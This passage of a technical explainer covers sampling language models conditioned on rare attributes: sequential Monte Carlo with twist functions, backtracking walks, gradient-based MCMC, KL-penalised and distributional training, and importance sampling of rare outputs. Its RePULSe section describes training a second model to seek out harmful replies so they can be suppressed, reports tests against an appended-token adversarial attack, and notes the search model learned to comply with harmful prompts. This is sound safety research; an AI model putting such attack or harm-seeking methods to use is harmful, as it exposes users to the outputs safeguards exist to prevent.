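3. Resample: if the effective sample size has fallen below a threshold, often half the number of particles, draw a new set of particles from the current ones, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Some particles get several copies and others none. All the copies then get equal weights.

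When g guides the sampling, the factor for a new token is

[p(token | prefix) / q(token | prefix)] × [g(prefix, token) / g(prefix)]

Suppose the attribute is that a hotel review is favourable. Four particles all contain the text "The room", with g = 0.25. The base model is the proposal, so the first fraction is 1 and only the change in g affects the weights.

| Particle after extending | New g | Weight | Share of total weight | Expected copies |
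|---|---|---|---|---|
| The room smelled | 0.05 | 0.2 | 4% | 0.17 |
| The room lacked | 0.10 | 0.4 | 8% | 0.33 |
| The room felt | 0.15 | 0.6 | 12.5% | 0.5 |
| The room sparkled | 0.90 | 3.6 | 75% | 3 |

The effective sample size is 1.7, which is below half of four, so the program resamples. A typical result is three copies of "The room sparkled" and one of "The room felt". The copies soon diverge because each draws its own next token.

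At the last token, the verifier's result replaces g, so a text without the attribute gets a weight of zero. The intermediate values of g cancel along any one text, so an inaccurate g makes sampling less efficient but doesn't change the target distribution, as long as g is never zero for a prefix that could still lead to a text with the attribute. The average weights also estimate P(A). Here the average is 1.2, which revises the estimate for "The room" from 0.25 to 0.30. Zhao and colleagues show that the product of these averages over all the rounds is an unbiased estimate of the normalising constant, whatever the quality of g.

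The texts follow the target only approximately, and the approximation improves with the number of particles. With a single particle, resampling has no effect, and the program returns a sample from the proposal.

*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) uses the method to fill gaps in text, enforce syntactic rules and write text that fits two prompts at once. It reports that the method takes about as much computation as beam search, which also extends several partial texts side by side but keeps the most probable ones instead of sampling.

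### Twist functions

Zhao and colleagues call a learned g a twist function. Multiplying the base model's probability of each prefix by the twist function's value for that prefix, then rescaling, gives an intermediate target distribution for each prefix length. The particles after ten tokens should be distributed like the first ten tokens of conditioned texts, so that the finished texts follow the conditioned distribution. The ideal twist function is therefore h.

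A sampler can also use the twists to choose tokens. If q is the base model reweighted by the twists, the factor for each step becomes S(prefix) / g(prefix), where S is the sum that normalizes the reweighted token probabilities. This is the reciprocal of the leftover factor that distorts an uncorrected sampler, so the weights cancel the distortion exactly. Among proposals that choose one token at a time, this one gives the smallest variance in the weights for that step.

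To train the twists, Zhao and colleagues introduced contrastive twist learning, which minimises

sum over lengths t of KL( first t tokens of target texts ‖ twisted distribution at length t )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each training step raises the logarithm of the twist on openings of target texts and lowers it on openings drawn from the current twisted distribution. Once the two sets of openings have the same distribution, the changes cancel on average. The divergence is large when the twists give too little probability to an opening that target texts use. This is the more harmful error, because resampling would delete such openings early.

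Training the twists requires examples of target texts. If rejection sampling is too slow to provide them, Zhao and colleagues use weighted texts from the sampler with its current twists. If this sampler has never produced a certain kind of text with the attribute, the training examples won't include that kind.

They tested the method on TinyStories, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, with the prompt "Once upon a time, there was a". The target was stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one by rejection sampling can take hundreds of thousands of draws, and importance sampling from the base model generally found none. When tokens were sampled from the base model, resampling with the learned twists eventually gave nearly exact samples. If the twists were also used to choose tokens, the sampler needed orders of magnitude fewer particles,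 and resampling no longer made a difference.

A second comparison measured the sampler's divergence from the target when it draws single texts using the twists but without resampling. Lower values are better.

| How the twists were trained | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Filling a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.07 | 0.47 | 8.87 |
| On the recursion for h | 1.42 | 0.81 | 14.96 |
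| Telling target openings from base-model openings (SIXO) | 1.98 | 0.59 | 7.43 |
| Predicting the final label (FUDGE) | 2.00 | 0.77 | 19.85 |

A divergence of 1.07 means that the sampler typically gives a target text about a third of its correct probability. At 8.87, it gives about 1/7,000 of that probability, so filling gaps correctly would still take many particles. The gap-filling task was to write 15 tokens that lead up to ten given ones. Exact training examples for this task are easy to produce. The base model writes 25 tokens, the last ten serve as the given ending, and the first 15 are an exact sample of what could precede it.

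The toxic stories in the table come from an easier target, which weights each text by its probability of being toxic instead of requiring a 99% probability. Both story tests used one small model and one prompt, so they are weak evidence of how well twists can be learned for a large chatbot.

### Checking partial programs

Some attributes can be checked early without any training. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) divides such checks by how much computation they take. A grammar check is fast enough to run on every possible next token, so it serves as a mask that shapes the proposal. Running a half-written program on a test case is too slow for that, so it only affects the particles' weights. The checks must be sound, so that the sampler can safely discard any partial text that scores zero.

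The weights also correct the distortion caused by the mask. Each step multiplies a particle's weight by the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows. The earlier grammar accepts 00000 and every five-digit string beginning with 1, and masking produces 00000 half the time. After the first 0, the mask removes half of the probability at each of the four remaining steps, so 00000 gets a weight of 1/16, while strings that begin with 1 keep a weight of 1. The weighted shares are therefore 1/17 for 00000 and 16/17 for the strings that begin with 1, which are the correct probabilities.

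Loula and colleagues tested the method on writing Python code for data science, translating questions into database queries, inferring goals and designing molecules. Small open models that used the method outperformed models more than eight times as large. The method also did better than those that checked only finished texts, while using a fifth to a tenth as many particles. Correcting the mask, adding the computationally intensive checks and resampling each improved the results. The methods whose output was closest to the target distribution performed best.

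These tasks suit the method because errors in code and molecules often appear early, and a program can detect them with certainty. It is rarely as clear from a half-written remark that it will turn out snide.

### How resampling fails

Without resampling, the weight soon concentrates on a few particles, which statisticians call weight degeneracy. Suppose each token multiplies a particle's weight by either 1.1 or 1/1.1, with equal chance. After 500 tokens, 1,000 particles have an effective sample size of only about 11.

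Resampling prevents this, but it reduces variety. Even when 100 particles have equal weights, drawing 100 at random with replacement leaves out about 37 of them. If the program resamples after every token, all the particles will descend from a single one after about 200 rounds on average, so they will share the same opening. Unequal weights make this happen sooner.

The effective sample size does not reveal the loss of ancestors, because resampling makes the weights equal and so returns the effective sample size to its maximum. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) notes that this loss is a classical result, and examines its mismatch with the effective sample size in diffusion language models, which don't write strictly from left to right. Resampling only when the effective sample size is low slows the loss, as do schemes such as systematic resampling, which spaces its draws evenly and so keeps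 every particle once when the weights are equal.

A rare attribute causes a different failure if nothing in the text signals it until late. Suppose h is 0.0001 for every prefix until the final sentence. Even with exact twists, all the weights stay equal until then, so resampling cannot favour the particles that will succeed. If the attribute then depends on the last token, 100 particles do no better than 100 draws from the base model. Using the twists to choose that token would help, but only if their values distinguish the rare token that produces the attribute from the others.

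*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) suggests trying to create an earlier signal by favouring partial sentences that contain words typical of the desired grammatical construction, which reduces the variance of the weights without changing the target. With few particles, however, a misleading cue can still cause resampling to delete every text that would have reached the construction in another way.

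### How accurate the lookahead must be

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, prove how many particles are enough when g meets two conditions. First, adding one step, which can be a token or a whole sentence, never changes g by more than a factor of L. Second, g for a prefix is within a factor of 1 + ε of the average of g over its next steps under the base model. The second condition limits the Bellman error, which is how far g is from satisfying the recursion for h.

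For a text of T steps, with the base model as the proposal, it is enough to use

N = L^6 × T × (1 + ε)^(6(T − 1)) / (2δ)

particles. Here δ is the permitted total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the sampler and the target give to any set of texts. Zhu and Lu also prove a lower bound for every method that can only draw steps from the base model and look up g. In the worst case, the work grows at least in proportion to (1 + ε)^(2T/3). The table uses T = 100, L = 2 and δ = 0.1.

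| Bellman error ε | Particles that are enough | (1 + ε)^(2T/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 58,000 | 1.07 |
| 0.01 | 12 million | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 10^29 | 575 |

The guarantee is far above the lower bound, so neither is a useful forecast of the actual work. But both grow exponentially with length if ε stays fixed. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so that doubling the length of the texts halves the permitted error at each step, the exponential factor stays bounded and the total work grows only as T²/δ.

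A yes-or-no verifier violates the first condition. A text that fails has a final score of zero, so no finite L can bound the ratio between that score and the one before it. The theorem covers tilted distributions with bounded rewards, but not strict conditioning on an attribute. It also requires both conditions to hold at every prefix, including prefixes the model almost never generates, and no test on sampled texts can confirm that they do.

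### How small errors compound

Rohatgi and colleagues show the effect of a small bias with their toy model, which writes a, b and c at random and must avoid c. Suppose g is exact except that it is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is a. Half the letters should be a, but the sampler writes a 52.4% of the time. The total variation distance from the target grows with the length of the text, from about 0.19 at 100 letters to about 0.55 at 1,000 and about 0.98 at 10,000, where the two distributions hardly overlap.

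A delay in g can be worse than a bias. In their other example, a model writes fair binary digits, and the tilt multiplies a text's weight by e for each 1, so 73% of the digits should be 1s. If g gives each prefix the score that was correct one digit earlier, the score is the same whether the new digit is 0 or 1, so the sampler has no guidance and writes 1s half the time. The score reflects each digit only after the next one is written, and a sampler that never goes back can't change the earlier digit.

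### Backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues therefore let the sampler erase tokens. Their method, VGB, treats all partial texts as a tree and walks around it at random. From a given prefix, it chooses between these moves:

- adding token v, with weight p(v | prefix) × g(prefix, v)
- erasing the last token, with weight g(prefix)

The walk also stays where it is half the time, which makes its distribution converge. If g is exact, the recursion makes the weights for adding a token sum to g(prefix), so the walk erases as often as it adds. If g(prefix) is three times the average of g over the next tokens, 3/4 of the walk's moves from that prefix are erasures. The walk is drawn to an overrated prefix at first, but it soon leaves again.

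This repairs the proportions because, in the long run, the walk crosses each link in the tree equally often in both directions. Let u be a prefix and uv the same prefix with one more token. The walk is at u in proportion to p(u), the prefix's probability under the base model, times the total weight of the moves from u. Moves from u to uv and from uv back to u therefore both occur in proportion to p(uv) × g(uv). A finished text y has only one link, so the walk spends time there in proportion to p(y) times the verifier's score for y. Errors in g at unfinished prefixes don't change these proportions. The construction generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 to turn approximate counting into sampling.

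The repair is slow even with exact values, because the length of the text goes up and down like the winnings in a fair coin-tossing game. Reaching 100 tokens takes about 10,000 steps. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if g is always within a factor of 1 + ε of h, and the verifier is available for finished texts, the number of steps needed grows as the square of the length times (1 + ε)^4, up to logarithmic factors. After that many steps the walk may be at an unfinished text. Repeating it until it ends at a finished one makes the total grow as the cube of the length, but a known modification brings this back to the square.

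This condition is weaker than Zhu and Lu's. A Bellman error of 1/T at each of T steps makes g wrong by at most a factor of about e, or 2.7, so it implies a constant bound on the total error. The reverse isn't true, because the delayed score is always within a factor of two of the correct one, but its error at each step doesn't shrink as texts get longer. Backtracking handles this case in polynomial time, while the particle bound grows exponentially.

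If g is accurate only on average over target texts, the guarantee is much weaker. The number of steps grows as the fifth power of the length, and the sampler is guaranteed only to give most target texts a minimum fraction of their correct probability. With 100 tokens and an error parameter ε of 1, that minimum is about 1/190,000 for 90% of target texts.

For rare attributes, the negative results matter more. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient method can give a useful guarantee if g is only known to have a small additive error, or a small relative error on average over the base model's own texts. Ordinary training on the base model's texts controls only these kinds of error, which is not enough when h is tiny.

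In tests with trained scores, VGB came closer to the target than the sampler without backtracking on the a, b and c task, and its advantage grew with length. On another artificial task, where the scores were informative at only some positions, VGB also found valid texts faster. With Qwen-2.5-0.5B writing test cases for a Python function, backtracking reduced the error in the distribution of lengths from 92.2 to 69.8, but made little difference to the types of object in the test cases or to their variety. When the same model had to write 32 tokens without the letter "e", GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those produced by masking.

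Most of these gains required additional computation. The tested version stopped as soon as it reached a finished text, to save time. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that this can bias the results, because the proof applies to a walk that has run long enough that its position no longer depends on where it started.

### The Metropolis–Hastings rule

A Markov chain can also move between finished texts. The program starts with one text, proposes a change, and either accepts the new text or keeps the old one. Let w(y) = p(y) × τ(y) be the unscaled target weight of a text y, and let q(y′ | y) be the probability of proposing y′ from y. The Metropolis–Hastings rule accepts y′ with probability

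min( 1, [w(y′) × q(y | y′)] / [w(y) × q(y′ | y)] )

The normalising constant cancels, so the program doesn't have to compute it. Suppose the new review is 0.4 times as probable as the old one under the base model, but scores 0.9 instead of 0.2. The ratio of their weights is then 0.4 × (0.9 / 0.2) = 1.8. If the proposal is equally likely in both directions, the program always accepts the change and accepts the reverse change 56% of the time. If the proposal makes this change three times as often as its reverse, the acceptance ratio for the change falls to 0.6.

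The rule makes each change as frequent as its reverse in the long run. If the proposals can eventually reach every target text, the chain's distribution converges to the target, but this can take arbitrarily long. For a yes-or-no attribute, the chain also needs a starting text that has the attribute, and finding one is often the hard part. If the proposals are fresh draws from the base model, the chain accepts exactly those with the attribute, so it produces new texts at the same rate as rejection sampling.

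Better proposals shorten the wait. Zhu and Lu use a guided sampler to generate each proposed text in full, record the text's weight, and then apply the rule to it. Under their conditions on g, reducing the permitted error from 0.1 to 0.001 takes about three times as many proposals, while their bound for sequential Monte Carlo requires 100 times as many particles. However, in their analysis the number of candidates the sampler compares at each step grows as T², so the total work grows as T³.

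The rule can also restore variety among particles. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) follows resampling with Metropolis–Hastings steps that change the copies so they are no longer identical.

### Following the gradient

Du, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Gradient-Based MCMC for Conditional Sampling of Text*, note that nearly every random replacement of a token makes a sentence improbable, so the chain rejects the change. Gibbs sampling avoids rejections by redrawing one token from its exact distribution given all the others. But replacing an early token changes the probabilities of all the later ones, so redrawing a single token with GPT-2 requires evaluating 50,257 versions of the text, one for each token in the vocabulary.

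Gradients can help identify which replacements to try. MuCoLa (Sachin Kumar, Biswajit Paria and Yulia Tsvetkov, 2022) represents each token by its embedding. It moves all the embeddings slightly in the direction that raises the text's target weight, adds random noise, and replaces each result with the nearest token. The method adapts Langevin dynamics, a standard sampler for continuous quantities.

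Du and colleagues show that MuCoLa doesn't converge to its stated target. Its moves depend only on the gradients at real texts, not on the texts' weights, so many different targets produce the same chain, which can be correct for at most one of them. Rounding adds another bias. Suppose "water" and "beer" should be equally common, but "beer" has close neighbours such as "booze". Many points near "beer" then round to a neighbour instead, so "beer" appears too rarely. The Metropolis–Hastings rule can't correct the sampler in practice, because the probability of each move is an intractable integral.

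They avoid the integral by moving only between sequences of real tokens. Their proposal gives each possible replacement a probability based on the gradient and the replacement's distance from the current token. The probabilities of a move and its reverse are both easy to compute, so the Metropolis–Hastings rule applies. The results below use a hybrid sampler that first proposes changes to all positions at once and later to one position at a time.

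| Method | Reviews of the requested type of food | Perplexity | Texts with the requested sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 12% | 5.1 | 55% | 21.3 |
| FUDGE | 30% | 5.6 | 57% | 24.3 |
| MuCoLa | 58% | 33.1 | 66% | 85.7 |
| Corrected hybrid | 99% | 5.2 | 96% | 23.6 |

The corrected sampler produced the requested texts far more often than MuCoLa, as measured by a separate classifier, and its texts were much more fluent. Du and colleagues say that this evaluation tests the quality of the texts, not whether the chain follows its target distribution.

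Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, combine gradients with left-to-right writing in a method they call Langevin-within-Gibbs. Alongside the response, the program keeps a second sequence of tokens as a guide, and alternates between two steps:

1. Starting from the current response, use the constraint's gradient to draw new guide tokens that satisfy the constraint better. The guide need not be fluent.
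2. Write the response again from left to right, favouring tokens whose embeddings are close to the guide token at the same position.

In the test of steering towards positive sentiment, one independent classifier gave the responses an average score of 0.975, compared with 0.899 for MuCoLa, and their perplexity was 11.8, compared with 34.8. In the test of avoiding toxicity, the highest toxicity score per prompt averaged 0.211, compared with 0.269. The method also generated more than twice as many tokens per second as BOLT, an earlier method that adjusts the token probabilities with continuous gradients.

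Despite its name, the method as tested isn't a sampler. It replaces the correct distribution for the guide with a single gradient step, always chooses the highest-scoring token when it rewrites the response, and returns whichever response satisfied the constraint best. Even an exact version would target a different distribution from the base model conditioned on the constraint, because the constraint applies to the guide and affects the response only indirectly. The results are good evidence that the method finds fluent texts with a given attribute, but not that those texts are typical of the base model's texts with that attribute.

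### Whether the chains arrive in time

A chain with the correct long-run distribution may take too long to reach it. Du and colleagues prove this for one family of simple distributions, using their gradient proposal without the Metropolis–Hastings correction. As the step size shrinks, the chain's long-run distribution approaches the target, but the time the chain needs to reach that long-run distribution grows at least exponentially in 1 divided by the step size. If the exponential factor is 20,000 at one step size, it is 400 million at half that size. Tiny steps are therefore not a practical substitute for the correction.

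Even with the correction, a chain can get stuck. A chain that changes one word at a time must pass through "truly worthless" or "utterly wonderful" to turn "utterly worthless" into "truly wonderful". If these are 1,000 times less probable than the starting phrase, the chain accepts such a change about once in 1,000 proposals. Changing the tone of a whole paragraph may require many such steps. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) describes a similar problem in chains over hypotheses written in plain language. As the hypotheses improve, better proposals become rare and the chain rejects nearly all the worse ones, so it can stagnate at a local optimum.

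The evidence of convergence on real language models is limited. Du and colleagues ran their chains on GPT-2 with texts of 20 tokens and no attribute, starting from random tokens. Within 100 iterations, the average log-probability of the texts came close to that of ordinary GPT-2 samples, while MuCoLa's stayed lower. A chain stuck among a few typical texts could match the ordinary samples' average, and a chain that always returned GPT-2's most probable text would exceed it. Du and colleagues are therefore wrong to treat that average as the best possible value, reached only by the correct distribution. Their samplers also fix the number of tokens in advance and can only replace tokens in place, so they can't insert a word or move a clause.

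No proposal can make the chain converge quickly for every attribute, because such a chain could be used to solve SAT quickly. When a formula has only one solution, the verifier scores every other assignment zero, so moving closer to the solution doesn't raise the score until the chain reaches it.

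## Training a model to produce the conditioned text directly

The samplers described so far leave the base model unchanged and do extra computation for every text. Training instead adjusts a copy of the base model until ordinary left-to-right generation produces texts with the attribute. Statisticians call this amortisation, because it spreads one large computation over many later samples. If training takes as much computation as ten million generations, and rejection sampling needs 10,000 draws per text, training uses less computation overall after about 1,000 texts.

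### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

Reinforcement learning draws texts from the model in training, scores them, and raises the probability of those that score above average. Without any restraint, the best possible model always writes the single highest-scoring text. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the base model. If π is the model in training, p the base model and r the reward, training maximises

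J(π) = average of r(y) under π − β × KL(π ‖ p)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain the penalty by working out which distribution maximises J. Both terms are averages over texts from π, so they combine into one sum:

J(π) = −β × sum over y of π(y) × log( π(y) / [p(y) × exp(r(y)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets is Z times the tilted distribution, here written p*. Substituting it gives

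J(π) = β × log Z − β × KL(π ‖ p*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and a divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The tilted distribution is therefore the unique optimum.

For a yes-or-no attribute, let the reward be 1 for texts in A and 0 for the rest. The tilt multiplies the probability of every text in A by the same factor, so their relative proportions are correct at any β. The share of texts with the attribute depends on β. If P(A) is 10^-4, the optimum has these shares:

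| β | Texts with the attribute |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 69% |
| 0.05 | 99.998% |

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, prove that the optimum approaches the conditioned distribution as β shrinks to zero. But at exactly zero, the objective no longer determines the proportions of the successful texts, so a model that always produces the same successful text scores as well as any other.

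A very small β is almost as risky. Suppose β = 0.001 and the model always writes the same text, which has a probability of 1% under the conditioned distribution. The model's divergence from that distribution is log 100, or 4.6, so J is only 0.0046 below its maximum. Failing the verifier in 1% of texts would lower J about twice as much. Training therefore rewards the model only a little for restoring the missing 99%.

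With graded rewards, a small β changes the target. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) calculate in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that at β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes a text more than 10^43 times as likely as another that was equally probable in the base model. They also object that when all correct answers earn the same reward, those that were rare in the base model stay rare. This is the correct result for conditioning. Their method adjusts the rewards to make all good answers equally probable, which suits a search for varied solutions but has a different target from conditioning.

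### The two directions of the divergence

The divergence in J is the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ p*), which averages over texts from the trained model, whereas the forward KL, KL(p* ‖ π), averages over texts from the target. Both are zero when the model matches the target exactly, but they can rank imperfect models differently.

Suppose the attribute is that a film review is negative, and that negative reviews are either angry or sarcastic. The target is a tilted distribution in which 1% of reviews are still not negative. Two imperfect models compare with it as follows:

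| Distribution | Angry | Sarcastic | Not negative | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow model | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.44 | 1.13 |
| Broad model | 36% | 24% | 40% | 1.18 | 0.46 |

The reverse KL is lower for the narrow model, even though that model has nearly lost the sarcastic reviews. The reverse KL is an average over the model's own texts, so a text the model never writes contributes nothing, and dropping it adds little to the total. The forward KL is lower for the broad model, because it penalises giving too little probability to anything the target contains. The broad model is also more useful to someone who still has the verifier. Filtering its output takes about 1.7 draws per negative review and leaves angry and sarcastic ones in nearly the right proportions, whereas filtering the narrow model's output leaves 98 angry reviews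 for every sarcastic one.

GX-Chen and colleagues stress that the usual description of reverse KL as narrow and forward KL as broad applies when the model can't represent the target. If the model is flexible enough to represent it, minimizing either KL has the same optimum. Large language models are very flexible, but training may stop far from the optimum. Kruszewski and colleagues leave open how much of the lost variety comes from the course of training and how much from the limits of the model.

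A fall in overall variety isn't always a fault, since removing unwanted texts also removes variety. If s is the share of the model's texts in A, the forward KL from the conditioned distribution separates into two parts:

KL( p(·|A) ‖ π ) = −log s + KL( p(·|A) ‖ π(·|A) )

The first part measures how often the model's text lacks the attribute, and the second measures how far the model distorts the relative probabilities of texts that have it. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) applies a similar separation to reinforcement learning, penalising only the reverse KL among correct answers. It reports better results on mathematics problems than with an ordinary penalty of similar strength.

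### Distributional policy gradients

Minimising the forward KL amounts to ordinary training on example texts, provided that the examples come from the target. Getting such examples is the original problem. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, use importance weights instead:

1. Draw texts from a proposal q, which is at first the base model.
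2. Give each text the weight p(y)/q(y) if it has the attribute and zero otherwise.
3. Adjust π to raise the log-probability of each text in proportion to its weight.
4. If π is now closer to the target than q is, by an estimate of the forward KL, replace q with π.

The weights omit the unknown constant P(A), which would only change the size of the adjustments. The last step makes successes more common as training proceeds.

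Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 17 attributes, such as containing the word "Paris" or being very positive in tone. Their method came closer to the target than three forms of reinforcement learning. Penalised reinforcement learning produced the attribute slightly more often, but its texts were less varied. For the very positive tone, two sentences, including "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!", made up 80% of its 10,000 samples.

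The same framework can also handle a requirement that half of all texts have a property. Khalifa and colleagues did four runs on biographies, each with a target of 50% women and a single profession. Runs fell further short of the profession target when the profession was initially rarer. Sports biographies rose from 17.5% to 92.9% of the total, while science biographies started at 1.2% and reached 74.7%. The share of biographies about women rose from 7.4% to between 29% and 38%.

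Training on exact examples doesn't close this gap either. Khalifa and colleagues spent 48 hours drawing a million texts from GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing", and trained the model on most of them. At the point in training when the model best predicted the held-out examples, only 56% of the texts it generated contained the word. Further training raised this share, but by then the model was memorising its training examples.

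Kruszewski and colleagues use a family of divergences in which a setting α moves from forward KL near 0 to reverse KL near 1. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. The model trained with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, solved more of the 200 test problems than the original model on the first attempt, but the original model overtook it by 16 attempts. On one problem, the GRPO model wrote the same proof 16 times. The model trained with α = 0.25 solved the most problems within 256 attempts, while those trained with α near 1 solved the most on the first attempt. These results come from one model and one task, but they fit the two-model example, in which the better divergence depends on whether the user wants one success or all the kinds of success.

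### Why rare attributes leave little to learn from

Both kinds of training learn from the texts they draw. If P(A) is one in a million, a batch of 512 texts contains no success 99.95% of the time. Every reward is then zero, so reinforcement learning changes the model only through the penalty. A run of 200 batches of this size has about a 10% chance of containing at least one success. Distributional policy gradients that start from the base model have the same problem, since all the weights are zero. Replacing the proposal helps once there are some successes. In tests on words that occur in about one text in 100, 1,000 and 10,000, Khalifa and colleagues found that replacing it gave a larger advantage for rarer words.

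Rarity also makes it harder to train a model to avoid an output. Reinforcement learning directly lowers a bad text's probability only when the model writes that text. This happens less often as bad texts become rarer, so any further decline has to come increasingly from raising the probability of other texts or from what the model learns about similar ones.

### Finding bad outputs in order to suppress them

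Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second language model to find the bad texts. Their method, RePULSe, defines a distribution σ that favours low rewards:

σ(y) is proportional to π(y) × exp(−c × r(y))

At c = 5, one point less of reward multiplies a text's weight by about 148. The factor π(y) keeps the search on texts that the main model might really write, and σ changes as that model learns. For each prompt, the program does the following:

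1. It draws several texts from a proposal q, which can start as a copy of the main model.
2. It gives each text a weight proportional to σ(y)/q(y) and rescales the weights to sum to one.
3. It moves q closer to σ.
4. It draws other texts from the main model for an ordinary reinforcement learning update, and adds a second term that lowers the log-probability of the weighted bad texts.

A number α, unrelated to the α above, sets the strength of the second term. Values between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked best. Higher values lowered the average reward too much, and lower values did too little about the bad texts.

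The proposal, q, is trained to minimise the forward KL, because the second term can't suppress a kind of bad output that q never samples. Training uses the contrastive method for twist functions, where the twist is the ratio of q's next-token probability to the main model's. Distributional policy gradients did worse in the larger tests. When all of q's samples for a prompt were identical, distributional policy gradients raised that text's probability further, while the contrastive update cancelled out.

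One could also define σ as the main model conditioned on a reward below some threshold. This performed worse in limited tests, probably because a batch with no text below the threshold gives the proposal no training signal. The exponential weight still favours the lowest-reward texts in such a batch.

In a small test, DistilGPT2 continued "This man is a" with only two tokens, so Zhao and colleagues could calculate the exact probability of a swear word. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first, then hardly at all. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward. The test had no penalty for diverging from the base model, and typical outputs, such as "member member" and "contributor contributor", were hardly natural English.

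The main tests did include a penalty, and used 20,000 training prompts, some ordinary and some designed to provoke harm.

| | Smaller test | Larger test |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Longest reply | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Reward that counts as bad | Below −5 | Below −7 |
| Replies per evaluation | 50,000 | 10,000 |
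| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |

Zhao and colleagues compared RePULSe with two standard algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE, and with a version of REINFORCE that subtracts an extra penalty from low rewards. They also compared it with a version of RePULSe that used the main model as its own proposal. Every method got the same total number of samples. Because RePULSe draws two sets of texts at each step, it made half as many updates to the main model. It still produced fewer bad outputs for a given average return (the reward minus the penalty). With SmolLM, this advantage appeared only at the lower rates of bad output.

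On average, the effect of RePULSe's second term is similar to changing the reward to penalise low values. RePULSe's advantage over that method therefore seems to come mainly from finding the bad texts, not from punishing them more severely.

RePULSe also appeared to make the models more resistant to an automated attack that appends a misleading string of tokens to a request. An attack counted as successful if any of 1,000 replies was bad. The test used only ten requests, so each one accounts for ten percentage points of the success rate.

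These bad outputs probably made up roughly 0.01% of SmolLM's outputs and 0.3% of Llama's. The rates are inferred from another measure, in which Zhao and colleagues averaged that fraction of each model's worst outputs, having chosen the fractions to match the thresholds. It is unknown whether the method works for the one-in-a-million failures that motivate it. Zhao and colleagues expect the proposal to have less to learn from when the model starts with very few bad outputs.

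The method has other drawbacks. Near the optimum of the penalised objective, any further reduction in bad outputs must lower the average return. With weaker penalties, where training takes longer, RePULSe fell far behind standard methods that had twice as many updates. The proposal tended to write nonsense on ordinary prompts, so some of the training effort went into suppressing nonsense instead of harmful text. It also learned to comply with harmful prompts, and a capable proposal of this kind would be dangerous if someone stole it.

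Filtering would be a simpler way to remove these outputs. If one reply in 10,000 is bad, filtering takes barely more than one draw per reply on average. But the developer must run the verifier on every complete reply before the user sees it, which a trained model doesn't require.

### No guarantee of reaching the target

Rejection sampling is exact, and sequential Monte Carlo approaches the target distribution as the number of particles grows. Drawing more texts from a trained model, by contrast, gives a more precise estimate of that model's distribution but does not bring it closer to the target. It may also be impossible for any efficient left-to-right model to represent the target.

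The training objective J equals β log Z minus β times the divergence from the target. A higher J therefore means a smaller divergence, so Zhao and colleagues can use it to rank methods. But they can't calculate the size of the divergence from J, because Z is unknown. Training also usually stops before the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from the base model.

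Khalifa and colleagues estimate both Z and the forward KL with importance weights. Like any importance sampling estimates, these can miss text that the proposal rarely produces. If the proposal were the narrow model in the film example, both estimates could leave out sarcasm entirely and make that model appear close to the target.

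## Estimating the probability of a rare output by importance sampling

Importance sampling can estimate P(A), the probability that the base model's random reply to a fixed prompt is in a target event A. It draws replies from a proposal model q and weights them to correct for the difference between q and the base model. This means q can be useful even if it produces A far too often, or produces the replies in A in somewhat wrong proportions. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well q matches the base model's distribution conditioned on A.

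### Event scarcity and weight dispersion

The variance of the estimate has two sources, which Yang and colleagues call event scarcity and weight dispersion. In the earlier formula for the squared relative error, event scarcity is the term (1 − r)/r and weight dispersion is the term D/r, where r is the share of the proposal's texts that are in A. D also equals the variance of the weights of the texts in A divided by the square of their average weight.

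Raising r from 10^-4 to 0.05 cuts the scarcity from about 10,000 to 19. If all the weights are equal, an estimate with a relative error of 10% then takes 1,900 draws instead of a million. Raising r further to 0.95 can save at most another 1,900 draws. But if that increase also raises D from 0 to 100, the estimate takes about 10,500 draws, which is more than it took at r = 0.05.

### Why long texts make the weights unequal

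The weight of a text is the product, over all its tokens, of the base model's probability for the token divided by the proposal's. Everyday words affect this product as much as incriminating ones. Suppose two harmful replies differ only in ten everyday words, each with probability 0.5 under the proposal. If the base model gives each word a probability of 0.6 in one reply and 0.4 in the other, the weights differ by a factor of about 58.

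Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove a rule for how many draws such mismatches require. Estimating a small probability accurately takes roughly

exp( KL( p(·|A) ‖ q ) )

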